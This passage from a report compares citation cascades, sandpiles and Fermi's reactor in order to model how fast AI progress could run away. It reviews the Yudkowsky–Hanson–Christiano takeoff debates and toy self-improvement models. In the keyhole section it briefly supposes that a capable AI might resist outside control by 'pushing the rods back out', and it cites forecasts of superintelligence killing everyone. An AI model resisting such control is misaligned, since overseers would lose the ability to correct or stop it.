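In that analysis, papers with fewer than 50 to 70 citations were no longer being cited after 10 to 15 years, while the roughly 10% with more were still being cited. The same physicists put the threshold much higher in other analyses.

| Threshold | Papers | What changes there |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 70 citations | Physics, 1984 | Recent citations start to outweigh the accumulated total |
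| 600 to 1,000 after 25 years | Physics, 1984 | The estimated citation lifetime becomes infinite |
| 760 after 25 years | Physics, 1984 | A fitted line for the rate of fading crosses zero |
| 113 after 25 years | Economics, 1984 | As above |
| 55 after 25 years | Mathematics, 1984 | As above |
| 1,000 to 1,500 | Physics, 1980 to 1989 | Papers exceed the power law |

The figure of 50 to 70 comes from the 60 in the formula for c. It marks the point where c passes one half, not where R passes one. Golosovsky and Solomon (2013), in *The transition towards immortality*, explain the link between it and the higher figure by the spread of papers between research groups. They suggest that a group keeps citing a paper it has taken up for one or two generations of PhD students, or 6 to 10 years. Once a paper reaches 50 to 70 citations, it starts to spread to new groups, which extends its life. By the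 end of the 25 years, the papers that have spread fastest have more than 600 citations.

The higher figures come from fitting each paper's running total of citations with a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. The time the curve takes to level off is the paper's citation lifetime. This is five or six years for little-cited physics papers and longer for papers with more citations. At about 600 citations, the fitted curve no longer levels off. Such papers may still have finite lifetimes, because a 25-year record can't distinguish a lifetime of 100 years from an infinite one.

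In *Power-law citation distributions are not scale-free*, Golosovsky (2018) repeated the measurement for physics, economics and mathematics. He found that the fading rate (one divided by the lifetime) falls linearly with the logarithm of the number of citations. The threshold is the number of citations at which the rate reaches zero. Ordinary papers have a lifetime of 4.6 years in physics, 9 in economics and 11.8 in mathematics, so a mathematics paper needs far fewer citations than a physics paper to reach the threshold. He attributes the longer lifetimes in economics and mathematics to the habit of citing old papers in those subjects and to faster growth in the number of papers that the database covers.

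#### R for a paper with a thousand citations

Golosovsky also defines R directly for a paper's citations, as R = P × N. N is the average number of papers that cite each citing paper, and P is the chance that one of those papers also cites the original paper. If each citing paper attracts ten citations and one in twenty of the papers citing it also cites the original, R is 0.5. He concludes that R is below one for ordinary papers and above one for runaways.

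R rises with a paper's citation count because P does. If a new paper cites three papers that all cite the same source, its author has three chances to notice that source. Golosovsky and Solomon found that the author is then about nine times as likely to cite it as with one such paper, rather than three times. Highly cited sources have more of these multiple connections.

With the constants they published, their simplified equation gives an R of about 0.4 for a paper with 10 citations, 0.6 with 100 and 0.8 with 1,000, and R reaches one only at about 5,000. Golosovsky's later constants give about 0.5 at his threshold of 760 citations, although he warns that the simplified equation is unsuitable for quantitative estimates. His simulation with the full equation does reproduce the change from fading to growth near 760. The evidence that R passes one therefore comes from how long papers go on collecting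 citations, and the simplified calculation doesn't independently confirm it.

### A growing literature

A paper can keep collecting citations for 25 years either because each citation produces more than one other or because there are more authors to cite it. Golosovsky and Solomon estimate that the number of physics papers grew by 4.6% a year and the length of their reference lists by 2%. At those rates, the total number of references grows by about 6.6% a year, or roughly fivefold in 25 years. If a paper's share of all references falls by 6% a year, its yearly citations stay almost constant, and its lifetime looks very long.

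Subtracting growth of 6.6% a year from Golosovsky's line for physics raises the threshold at which a paper's share of all references stops falling from 760 citations to about 5,700. Hardly any paper would reach it, since the most cited physics paper of 1984 had about 6,000 citations by 2008. However, the physicists' estimates of growth differ, and one set of journals grew by only 1.3% a year. With that figure and the same growth in reference lists, the threshold would be about 2,100 citations.

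Golosovsky and Solomon partly corrected for the growth of the literature themselves by measuring time in "network years", each containing as many papers as appeared in 1984. On this clock, the average number of citations per paper levels off, while in calendar years it is still rising after 25 years. Highly cited papers still gain citations more than in proportion to the number they already have, with h reaching 1.28. So growth explains why the average keeps rising, but not why highly cited papers have this advantage. Golosovsky and Solomon report citation lifetimes only in calendar years.

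Whether growth should count towards R depends on the question. A reference copied by twice as many authors does have twice as many successors, but the extra ones come from hiring more scientists. Hiring is an outside input, like the drive in a sandpile, and R would fall if it stopped.

### Feedback or lasting differences

Self-exciting models divide events into background events, which happen anyway, and triggered events, which earlier events cause. If the modeller assumes a steady background rate when it actually changes, the model counts the extra background events in busy periods as triggered and overestimates R.

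Vladimir Filimonov and Didier Sornette, who study financial markets, found that shifts in background activity can make self-exciting models look nearly critical. Suppose a field publishes an average of 100 papers in quiet years and 300 in busy ones, with equal numbers of quiet and busy years, and no paper prompts any other. The variance of the yearly count is then 51 times the mean. In a self-exciting process with a steady background, this ratio is 1/(1−R)² over periods much longer than the delay between an event and its successors. An analyst who assumed such a process would estimate R at 0.86, when it is actually zero.

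Citations are vulnerable to the same mistake, because papers with equal totals may still differ in usefulness. Suppose there is no feedback at all. Each paper has a fixed yearly rate of citations, the average rate is a tenth of the paper's total, and papers with equal totals have rates that typically differ from the average by about 40%. Papers with a high rate would do well in both of any two successive years, and the correlation between years would be

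c = k/(k + 60)

This is almost exactly the formula Golosovsky and Solomon measured, so the correlation alone is weak evidence for feedback. But they found nearly the same curve for papers of different ages. If differences between papers, rather than feedback, produced the correlation, the curve should shift as yearly citations decline with age, unless those differences happened to widen at the right pace.

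The later work is harder to dismiss because its model estimates a fitness for each paper from its first two or three years, and the feedback comes from tracing who cites whom. The simulation predicted the distribution of citations up to 25 years after publication. A version with constant P failed for papers with more than about 100 citations, so something beyond early popularity must help the most cited papers. This could be copying, or some methods may prove useful to more and more fields, as the method for modelling atoms in metals may have done.

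### From citations to discoveries

Even a perfect measurement of copying would not show how many discoveries each discovery produces. A cited paper may have contributed nothing to the work that cites it, and a paper may use an idea without citing its source. Simkin and Roychowdhury give the example of the gamma function, which Leonhard Euler introduced. Probably more papers use it every year, but hardly any cite Euler. Golosovsky and Solomon likewise expect citations of their runaways to decline eventually, as the contents become common knowledge. A citation cascade may therefore end because an idea has failed or because everyone has accepted it.

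A closer substitute for a cascade of discoveries includes the papers that cite a paper, the papers that cite those, and so on. *Citation Cascade and the Evolution of Topic Relevance* (Min, Chen and colleagues, 2020) traced such cascades through more than 450,000 articles in American Physical Society journals, linked by over six million citations. Half of the cascades were less than 10 generations deep, about 10% went beyond 30, and the deepest passed 60. The largest contained almost 250,000 articles, more than half of the collection.

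These sizes are weak evidence about R, because each article belongs to many cascades at once. An average article in the collection receives about 13 citations from the others. Counting each citation as one successor gives an R of 13, far above the critical point, but it also counts each article about 13 times, because an average article cites about 13 others in the collection. If each article instead divides one unit of credit equally among the articles it cites, the average R is one in a literature of constant size, because the total credit equals the number of articles. This would be true even if no paper influenced any other.

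A meaningful value of R requires knowing what share of the credit for each paper belongs to earlier papers rather than to other sources, such as new instruments, new data or the author's own ideas. If other sources accounted for a fifth of the credit, R would be 0.8. None of these studies measures that share.

Min and colleagues measured how quickly the subject of a cascade changes. Physicists gave most of these articles topic codes, and Min and colleagues compared the first article's codes with those of its descendants. They divided the number of codes that two articles share by the number of different codes the two have between them. This ratio averages just over 0.5 for articles that cite the first one directly. It is still above 0.25 in the fourth generation but below 0.1 by about the eighth. After the tenth, it is about the same as in a network with randomly shuffled citations.

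In most of the 206 cascades that reached a depth of exactly 50, the number of articles per generation rose and fell, then rose and fell again after about the 20th generation. Min and colleagues suspect that papers on other topics drive the second wave. Attributing the whole cascade to the first article would therefore credit it with a burst that probably had other causes. Min and colleagues recommend following a paper's influence for two to four generations. That is too short to test for criticality, because about a quarter of cascades last more than four generations at R = 0.9, compared with about a third at R = 1.

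The average overlap in topics between an article and the papers that cite it also falls as the article's direct citations rise. It is especially low for articles with more than 1,000 direct citations, the range in which the runaways appear. Min and colleagues take this as a sign that the most influential work is useful well outside its own field. A runaway paper of this kind resembles a tool that many fields adopt, and its citations can grow for decades without one discovery in its own field leading to the next.

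## Three expectations for AI: bursts, runaway growth or many small steps

Citation records do not show R, the average number of further discoveries each discovery produces, so people who forecast AI progress argue mostly from comparisons. If AI research resembles a sandpile, it will advance in jumps of every size that end on their own. If it resembles a nuclear reactor, progress may look ordinary until R passes one and then run away. If it resembles most other technologies, it will advance through many small steps.

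Which of these expectations is right affects what people should do now. Scott Alexander argues in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten) that the slower the transition to powerful AI, the less it matters to get every technical detail right in advance, and the more it matters to steer governments and companies.

### AI as a sandpile

Matt Runchey's 2026 essay series *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials* gives the fullest discussion of AI as a sandpile. It grew out of his reply to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, which criticizes people who dismiss rapid AI progress because every exponential curve eventually flattens into an S-shape. Runchey suspects that arguments about the shape of the curve miss the point. The sizes of a sandpile's avalanches follow a predictable distribution, even though nobody can predict the next avalanche. If AI behaves the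 same way, forecasters should measure its jumps and estimate how often large ones occur.

He says he does not know whether the sandpile framework fits AI, and he doubts that anyone has the data to find out.

The view seems to have no better-known defender. *Over the Edge of Chaos?* (2024), the closest academic work, uses simulations to argue that AI systems may stop improving or become unstable once their complexity passes a critical threshold. But avalanches of every size would come only from a system that keeps returning to its threshold, not from one that crosses it by growing too complex. The case for bursts in AI therefore rests mainly on the general models of technology described earlier, in which a burst ends because it has used up the tension that built up before it.

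AI research may also lack the sandpile's slow drive. If researchers started 100 new lines of work a month, R were one, and each successor took a month to appear, several hundred cascades would be active at any time. Their overlap would remove the quiet periods between bursts from the total, although a narrow topic might still have them.

### What a test for bursts would need

Runchey lists four requirements for a record that could settle the matter:

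1. It must contain at least a few hundred jumps, because smaller samples cannot separate a power law from other heavy tails.
2. The sizes of the jumps must span at least two or three orders of magnitude.
3. The inputs that set off the jumps, like grains of sand, must be roughly interchangeable.
4. The measure of size must mean the same thing for small jumps as for large ones.

A record of a few hundred jumps could rule out a system well below the critical point, but not one just below it. If the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, about 24 of 300 cascades should reach 100 members at R = 1, compared with about 21 at R = 0.99 and about five at R = 0.9.

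Runchey then tries three records, and none meets all his requirements. Results on AI benchmarks, or standard tests, provide thousands of jumps, but the size of each jump depends on how much room the test leaves for improvement. For example, one model may raise the best score from 30% to 65%, and a later one from 95% to 97.5%. Both halve the number of errors, yet the earlier gain is 14 times as large in percentage points. A logit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, cuts that ratio to about two. Runchey mentions this correction but warns that every correction adds its own assumptions. He also suspects that the record would mostly reflect which benchmarks people had built by then.

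The next candidate is the largest gain in capability during each doubling of the computing power used for training. He counts only 25 to 30 doublings since about 2010, and they are hard to compare because the design of AI systems changed so much over that period. Restricting the record to transformers, the design behind current language models, leaves about eight years and 15 to 30 large training runs.

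People care most about jumps such as the release of ChatGPT, when a new ability reaches the public. Runchey counts about a dozen, and there is no agreed unit for how much each changed the world.

If someone did find a suitable record, he would expect one of three results. Jumps that follow a bell curve would justify the usual practice of extrapolating trends. A power law with an exponent between about one and three would favour the sandpile model, though not conclusively, because cumulative advantage, random stopping and a mixture of fields with different values of R can also produce exponents in that range. Any other heavy tail would point to another mechanism.

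Even a well-measured distribution of past jumps could miss the event that matters most. In another essay in the series, Runchey describes the "dragon-kings" of the physicist Didier Sornette, who argues that the largest events in many systems do not belong to the tail of the power law. They come from a separate mechanism, such as positive feedback, that operates only under certain conditions. If AI has such a mechanism and it has not yet started to operate, the record of past jumps will not show it.

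### Fermi's reactor

The best-known argument for such a mechanism comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a series of blog posts in late 2008, later collected in a book, he and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether an AI that improves itself could suddenly leave the rest of the world behind, which Yudkowsky calls "FOOM". One of his posts, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, tells the story of the first nuclear reactor.

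In 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team stacked layers of uranium and graphite in a squash court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. Physicists write k for the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another fission, so k is the reactor's R. Each new layer raised k slightly, because neutrons had more uranium to hit before they escaped. Fermi calculated that k would reach one between layers 56 and 57.

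The team added layer 57 with neutron-absorbing rods in place, which kept the pile subcritical. On 2 December they pulled the last rod out a little at a time. After each pull the neutron count rose and levelled off, as Fermi had predicted. At 3:25 p.m. he ordered another twelve inches and announced that this time the count would not level off. With k at 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later, by which time it had grown about 16,000-fold.

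The formula for the mean size of a cascade explains why the neutron count levelled off earlier. A few stray neutrons are always present, and the cascades they start get larger on average as k rises, reaching almost 1,700 members at k = 0.9994, so the count settles at a higher level after each pull. Above k = 1 the count never settles. A small, smooth rise in k from 0.9994 to 1.0006 is therefore enough to make the count double every two minutes instead of levelling off.

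Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, adds that the growth was slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late. The prompt neutrons alone gave a k of 0.9946, so the reaction could not sustain itself without the delayed ones. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Doubling at that k takes about 1,155 generations, so the average generation lasted about a tenth of a second in Fermi's pile and would have lasted less than a ten-thousandth of a second without delayed neutrons.

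Yudkowsky called the comparison between the reactor and AI inexact in 2008, and in 2013 he said he was not arguing by analogy. The reactor example shows that smoothly increasing one number can have an abrupt result, but it is not evidence of that number's value in AI research.

### Cascades, cycles and insight

In the same 2008 post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky distinguishes several ways for steady effort to produce sudden change. One is a cascade, a chain in which one thing leads to another, even if the links are very different. For example, farming led to regular trade, trade led to records of debts, and those records led to writing. Farming also produced the surpluses and cities that allowed some people to specialize. He guesses that a chain of this kind separated human brains from those of chimpanzees, although natural selection never sped up. He admits that predicting what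 will set off a cascade is very difficult.

A cycle is a cascade that repeats the same step, with the output of each round becoming the input of the next. The reactor is a cycle, and so is much of the economy. Yudkowsky's example is a person who turns a potato and an hour of labour into a potato clock, sells it for two potatoes and starts again. Because the rounds are alike, an economist can measure the return on each one, just as Fermi could calculate k.

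An insight, in his sense, is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, such as Newton's calculus. He finds something similar in the ribosome, the part of the cell that builds proteins, which when it first evolved could make far more kinds of protein than the cell needed. One insight often leads to another, but insights do not cycle, because nobody can repeat what Newton did to get a calculus twice as powerful.

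In this report's terms, a cycle has a stable R, while in other cascades R can change at every link. An insight raises R for many later events. A self-improving AI would not be a pure cycle, because it cannot repeatedly apply the same improvement to the same line of code. Yudkowsky therefore does not expect its growth to follow a smooth, calculable exponential curve. He suggests considering the AI's average multiplication factor rather than the details. However, an average over past improvements would be a poor predictor of future ones if the easiest come first.

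### Why R might not stay near one

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky sketches the arguments for three ranges of k in AI research.

- **Fizzle, k below one.** Suppose that the improvement an AI can make to itself grows only as the logarithm of the work it does. A thousand units of work then bring 6.908 units of improvement, and reinvesting these raises the total only to 6.915.
- **Combustion, k slightly above one.** The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades while people reinvested their discoveries. AI systems would join that process and gradually speed it up. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, while noting that Hanson has not confirmed it.
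- **Explosion, k well above one on short timescales.** People have never been able to use their inventions to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could do the equivalent by rewriting its software or acquiring more computers, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories.

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a process that feeds on its own output should either die out quickly or explode. He thinks it is unlikely to stay between the two, because that would take "an exactly right law of diminishing returns", which he compares to flying through a keyhole.

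The shorter each round of improvement, the smaller the range of R that produces growth on a human timescale. If a round takes a year, the pace of progress doubles every one to ten years when R is between 1.07 and 2. With rounds of a month, R must be between about 1.006 and 1.06, and with rounds of a day, between about 1.0002 and 1.002. A commenter on the post objected that Yudkowsky had also said nobody could predict the course of a takeoff quantitatively, so it was odd to rule out a six-month takeoff. Yudkowsky replied that one can estimate the size of a target without knowing exactly where something will land.

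The sandpile is a counterexample to the keyhole argument, because it reaches R = 1 from almost any starting state and stays there. The keyhole argument holds only if nothing steers the system towards R = 1. Fermi's reactor had no such mechanism, and k stayed where people set it with control rods. Yudkowsky suggests that outside control might be harder with AI, because a capable AI, unlike uranium bricks, might try to push the rods back out. Whether AI progress is more like the sandpile or the reactor therefore depends largely on whether anything in AI research lowers R when it rises above one.

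Yudkowsky still makes the threshold argument but relies on it less. He and Nate Soares accept in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their book, that some measures of AI progress look smooth. One example is the roughly exponential growth that the organization METR has found in the length of tasks AI systems can complete. They answer that k in a reactor also rises smoothly, and that nobody knows how far AI is from any threshold. But they also write that thresholds matter little to their main claim, that artificial superintelligence would kill everyone whether it arrived quickly or slowly.

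### Hanson's case for many small steps

Hanson argues that AI would far outpace everyone else only if its progress were unusually "lumpy", meaning that most of it came in a few large pieces. A team that found one of these might jump far ahead of its rivals. But on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he writes that, according to the literature on innovation, many small innovations provide most of the value. He accepts that there are exceptions, including nuclear weapons and the origin of humans.

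In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that the best locomotives have improved somewhat unevenly since about 1800, but that the biggest jumps make up only a small part of the total improvement. He added that a big idea usually needs many smaller ones before it works, which spreads its effect over time.

Lumpiness also affects how much warning people would get. Suppose that human-level AI is two centuries away on average. If it depends on a single discovery that could come at any time, the chance is about half a percent every year, including next year. If it depends on thousands of small discoveries, it would take about two centuries, give or take 10%, and anyone could see it coming.

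Progress in many small steps can still be fast. Hanson expects rapid change once AI can replace nearly all human workers, but he expects it to spread across the world instead of starting in one system. Yudkowsky summarizes a model of Hanson's in which the economy ends up doubling in months.

#### One surprise or two

The two men also disagreed about AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed earlier Go programs without learning from human games. Yudkowsky saw it as evidence for his view. Hanson replied that one very large earthquake or terrorist attack should not much change anyone's estimate of the overall distribution of such events, and neither should one big gain in AI. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. If one theory predicts an average of one big gain every century and another predicts one every decade, seeing exactly one in ten years multiplies the odds in favour of the second theory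 by about four, and seeing two multiplies them by about 40.

However, the comparison with earthquakes doesn't fit well with a belief in small steps, because the largest earthquakes release most of the energy. If AI advances were distributed that way, progress would be closer to Runchey's sandpile than to the locomotive, because surprises would account for most of it even though no single one would be remarkable.

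#### The citation test

Hanson proposed using citations to test whether AI is an exception. Research in *Science* had found that most disciplines have almost the same distribution of citations once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. Hanson reasoned that if AI research were much lumpier than other research, its citations should be more concentrated in a few papers. He expected to find little difference, even in the most recent years.

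The test assumes that citations reflect the size of advances. Hanson soon pointed out that they might depend only on a paper's rank within its field. Suppose that the three best advances in one field have sizes of 1, 2 and 3, and in another 1, 100 and 10,000. If citations depend only on rank, the two fields will have the same citation curve, although the second is far lumpier. Hanson thought it unlikely that citations worked this way. But if authors copy as many references as Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated, copying could produce much the same curve in every field, whatever the sizes of the advances. Unusually concentrated citations in AI would therefore support Yudkowsky more strongly than an ordinary curve would support Hanson.

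Hanson later suggested that patent values might be more relevant. This choice makes a large difference in Silverberg and Verspagen's patent data. If their power laws held for all patents, the top 1% would receive only about 3% of the citations (tail index 4), but about 90% of the income in a typical sample of 10,000 patents (tail index 0.7). Most of the value would then lie in small steps when measured by citations, but in a few large ones when measured by income.

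#### When a small step becomes the largest

We could also learn little from the sizes of past lumps if AI had a threshold like the reactor's. Layer 57 was no bigger than layer 56, but it took the reactor past the threshold because the earlier layers had already raised k almost to one. In the same way, a modest improvement to an AI system could push R past one, and the whole runaway cascade would then count as its effect.

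A commenter on Overcoming Bias used the atomic bomb as an example of small improvements adding up to a sudden jump. Each improvement left the largest possible yield at zero, but together they raised it to 22 kilotons. AI Impacts' *The Biggest Technological Leaps* estimates that this jump equaled about 6,000 years of progress in explosives at the earlier rate. Such jumps are rare, and AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no convincing reason to think one is more likely in AI than in other technologies, though it treats the question as open.

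### Christiano's reply on criticality

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that many people will compete to reach an obviously very valuable goal in many different ways, and that in fields with a lot of spending and impact, most progress is gradual by most measures. He therefore thinks that anyone who predicts a sudden jump in AI has to explain why AI would be an exception. He says people could have given an excellent explanation for nuclear weapons in advance, but that the criticality argument for AI works only for someone who rejects these premises altogether.

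Critics answered that Christiano's rule depends on where one draws the boundaries of a field. If a small team makes a sudden breakthrough, a defender can always say the field wasn't crowded because nobody else was working on that approach. Christiano replied that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, and that in important fields it attracts attention and money long before it pulls ahead. Startups sometimes surprise everyone, but he thinks they account for a very small share of all progress.

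He also disputes the importance of the threshold. He expects k to pass one well before any takeoff, after which AI progress speeds up at a pace that people can measure and extrapolate. The reactor's numbers support him if feedback in AI research is slow. With a k of 1.0006 and a generation time of one month, the pace of progress would take 96 years to double. Fermi's pile was dangerous because its generations were short, so the threshold argument for AI holds only if generations are also short or R quickly climbs far above one.

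Christiano sees no reason why AI should become exceptionally good at AI research before it can do other things. He guessed in 2022 that AI would surpass people at 15% to 60% of tasks before it surpassed them at improving AI. He also expected people to keep contributing to the parts of research that machines did badly, which would spread the acceleration over years. A researcher on Yudkowsky's side conceded in reply that the two of them may once have confused the threshold for self-improvement with other thresholds, such as the one that separates humans from chimpanzees.

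#### An hour before the pile went critical

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated a related claim, that before there is an incredibly powerful AI there will be a slightly less powerful one that already transforms the world. Yudkowsky replied that an almost critical nuclear pile did exist before the first critical one, "one hour earlier". He argued that an early version of a technology can contain 95% of the ideas and have almost none of the impact. He said chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design, yet none of them got 10% of the way to the Moon.

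Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, so a small change in their brains could change their usefulness abruptly. Companies that build AI do optimize for usefulness, so he expects AI's usefulness to improve more steadily. Yudkowsky replied that at least one small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must produce very general abilities, since evolution found one.

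They also make different predictions about economic growth. Christiano expects the world economy to double over some four-year period (about 19% growth a year) before it first doubles in a single year. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay around 5% until everything ends abruptly. His forecast is hard to test in time, because ordinary growth fits it until the last moment. He has made a similar complaint about Hanson, asking what could change Hanson's mind short of the end of the world.

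Christiano's forecasts are easier to check. In 2022 he predicted that by the time AI doubles the pace of AI research, similar systems will earn at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year outside AI research, and probably about a trillion. He also expected individual innovations to cut the computing power needed for an impressive result by a factor of two, or perhaps ten, but not 100.

### What each view predicts

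The entries for bursts follow from the sandpile model, since Runchey makes no forecast of his own.

| View | Jump sizes | Quiet periods | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts | Every size, with no typical jump; the largest make up much of the total | Long ones between large bursts, unless many cascades overlap | Steady over the long run if the drive is steady, but erratic in a short record |
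| Runaway growth | Ordinary until R passes one, then a cascade that outweighs everything before it | None needed; ordinary progress may continue until the threshold | Close to the old trend, then rising until something outside stops it |
| Many small steps | Mostly small; the largest make up a small share of the total, as in other fields | None in the field as a whole | Smooth, but possibly much faster as AI takes over more of the work |

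## Whether AI research would stay at the critical point or pass through it

Yudkowsky's keyhole argument fails if some mechanism returns R to one, as happens in a sandpile. Nobody has shown that AI research has such a mechanism, but a few simple models illustrate what it would have to do and what else could stop a runaway.

### A toy model in which R can move

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from data. Let A be the number of improvements in one generation of AI research. From each generation to the next,

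- A changes by (R − 1)A + h, where h is the number of improvements that start unprompted;
- R changes by d − cA, where d is the slow drive and c is the net amount by which each improvement lowers R.

The rule for A is the average behaviour of a branching process, with a trickle of new cascades. R was fixed in the branching process, but it changes in this model. In quiet times R rises by d per generation, because something outside the cascades makes each improvement lead to more new ones. Each improvement lowers R by c, for example by using up an idea that someone else would have had.

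If c is positive, the two quantities settle where neither changes:

A = d/c and R = 1 − hc/d

With h = 0.2, d = 0.01 and c = 0.001, there are 10 improvements per generation and R settles at 0.98 without being tuned to that value. If R starts higher, the extra improvements bring it down, and if it starts lower, the drive raises it.

Over any long period in which R has no trend, the drive and the corrections must cancel, so the average pace is d/c and doubles if the drive doubles. The number of unprompted starts doesn't affect the pace, but it does affect how the improvements are grouped. With h = 0.2, a new cascade starts every five generations on average and has an average of 50 members. With h = 1, R settles at 0.9 and cascades average 10 members. Both cases produce 10 improvements per generation.

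Real improvements come in whole numbers and at random, so R would not stay at 0.98. During a quiet spell it would drift above one until a new start grew into a burst. A burst of 100 improvements lowers R by 0.1, which the drive takes ten quiet generations to restore. The correction also limits the largest bursts. With R fixed at 0.98, the cutoff would be about 4,900 improvements, but a burst of that size would lower R by 4.9, and no cascade lasts long enough for the drive to offset that.

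The drive also has to be slow. Because each correction arrives a generation late, the settled state is stable only if d² is smaller than hc. With the values above, each small swing around that state lasts about 63 generations and is about a quarter smaller than the last, but the swings would grow if d were 0.02.

If each improvement instead raises R on net, with c at −0.001, and R starts at 0.9 with two improvements per generation, then R passes one in the ninth generation. It keeps rising after that, because nothing in the model lowers it. Growth looks slow at first, reaching 10 improvements per generation by the 20th generation, but there are about 160 by the 30th and about 9,500 by the 35th.

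### Systems that correct themselves

Physicists describe the sandpile with a very similar pair of equations. *Feedback mechanisms for self-organization to the edge of a phase transition* (Buendía, di Santo and colleagues, 2020) gives a version in which the number of grains per box rises at a slow, constant rate and falls in proportion to the amount of toppling. The steady amount of toppling is the rate of input divided by the rate of loss, like d/c in the toy model. The pile reaches the exact critical point only in the limit where the input is infinitely slow compared with the losses.

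Networks of neurons are a closer comparison with research, because activity in them is not conserved. When a neuron fires, it uses up some of the chemical transmitter at its connections, so the next signal is weaker, and the supply recovers slowly. *Mechanisms of self-organized quasicriticality in neuronal networks models* (Kinouchi, Pazzini and Copelli, 2020) reviews many models of this kind. The simplest strengthens each connection by a constant amount at every step and weakens it by a constant amount whenever the neuron fires, which is the toy model's rule for R. Such networks swing around the critical point in a sawtooth pattern, and their avalanches follow a power law over a limited range.

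This arguably replaces one number that needs tuning with several others, but a wide range is much easier to hit than an exact value. In one of the models Kinouchi and colleagues review, the network comes close to criticality only when the level to which connections recover is between 1.7 and 2.3, and it stays subcritical when that level is below 1. They quote Hernandez-Urbina and Herrmann, who call a system self-organized if "nobody turns that knob but the system itself". *Paths to Self-Organized Criticality*, an older paper on the theory, uses the word more strictly. It holds that such systems have parameters and do not tune themselves, and that something outside slowly drives them through a change between frozen and active states.

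That change can also be abrupt. Buendía and colleagues show that the system then jumps between quiet and active states, so the same feedback produces some very large outbursts alongside those that follow a power law. AI research might behave this way if automating part of the work brought little benefit until AI systems could do every step.

### What could drive and restrain AI research

The most obvious candidate for d is computing power. More chips let researchers try more follow-ups to each result, and much of the growth in chips comes from investment and manufacturing, which no single improvement in AI software causes. New researchers, new data and methods from other fields could also raise R from outside.

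The best candidate for c is that easy gains get used up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples. AI developers have already removed duplicated text from the web pages they train on and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Each was a large gain that can't be repeated. Improvements also compete for the same computers and people to test them, so a burst can delay testing of the next idea.

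But AI improvements can also help people and machines do further research, which lowers c. Suppose each improvement lowers R by 0.003 by using up ideas and raises it by 0.002 by providing better tools. Then c is the difference, 0.001, and the model settles. If the tools got good enough to raise R by 0.004 per improvement, c would be −0.001 and the model would run away, even though ideas were running out just as fast.

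In the toy model, as c falls from 0.001 towards zero, the settled pace rises and R moves closer to one. Below c = 0.0005, the settled state is no longer stable and the swings grow. A field that was losing its restraint might therefore first look faster and more erratic. But a field with a stronger drive would look the same, since doubling d has the same two effects.

AI research also differs from a neuron, whose transmitter recovers by itself, because used-up ideas do not come back. If the outside drive weakens, R falls below one and stays there. The toy model avoids this only because it assumes a constant drive.

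### A surge that ends

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds the running out of ideas into a model of AI development. He measures capability by how cheaply AI systems can do a fixed set of research tasks, and compares two effects of a small gain in it. The gain makes further research more productive, which he calls recursive gain, but it also makes the remaining problems harder, which he calls frontier hardening. His reproduction number is

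R_AI = (recursive gain × share of it that gets through) / frontier hardening

Suppose a laboratory gets a small lead, worth 0.01 on his scale. Its next problems are harder, which makes its research 2% less productive. Its better AI tools could make the research 6% more productive, but only half of that gain survives testing, integration and training into the next system, leaving 3%. R_AI is the gain divided by the loss, 3%/2% = 1.5, so the lead grows. If only a quarter of the gain survived, R_AI would be 0.75 and the lead would fade.

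R_AI is the same kind of quantity as the R of a cascade, although it doesn't count individual inventions. A lead fades at a rate set by hardening and generates new lead at a rate set by the gain, so each unit of lead produces R_AI new units before it disappears.

The formula for R_AI doesn't include money or staff. Doubling the effort would use up the easy problems twice as fast and bring in help from AI twice as fast, so the ratio would stay the same. In this model, fast progress is therefore not a sign of self-amplification, and a system that has just passed R_AI = 1 may look like ordinary progress. Burtsev allows that computing power could change R_AI indirectly, for example by letting more of the gain through.

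The delay before an improvement leads to a better research tool limits how fast a lead can grow. However much effort goes into research, the growth rate cannot exceed ln(R_AI) divided by the delay. At an R_AI of 1.5 and a delay of half a year, the lead takes at least ten months to double.

#### Four scenarios

Burtsev assumes that the present approach to AI has a limit. On his capability scale, today's level is 0 and the limit is 1. Hardening increases without bound as capability approaches the limit, so R_AI must eventually fall towards zero. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI, broad competence at important tasks) at 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI, much better performance at the same tasks) at 0.8. The scenarios differ only in the recursive gain. The two R_AI columns in this table follow from his formula and settings.

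| Scenario | Recursive gain | R_AI today | Capability range where R_AI is above one | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | none | 24 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.13 | none | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weakly supercritical | 3 | 0.75 | 0.11 to 0.30 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 1.5 | 0 to 0.67 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 3.75 | 0 to 0.87 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

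Feedback can greatly speed up AI progress without becoming critical. In the smooth-scaling scenario, R_AI never exceeds about 0.18, yet superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. In the weakly supercritical scenario, R_AI drops back below one before AGI, but by then the surge has shortened the wait by 11 years.

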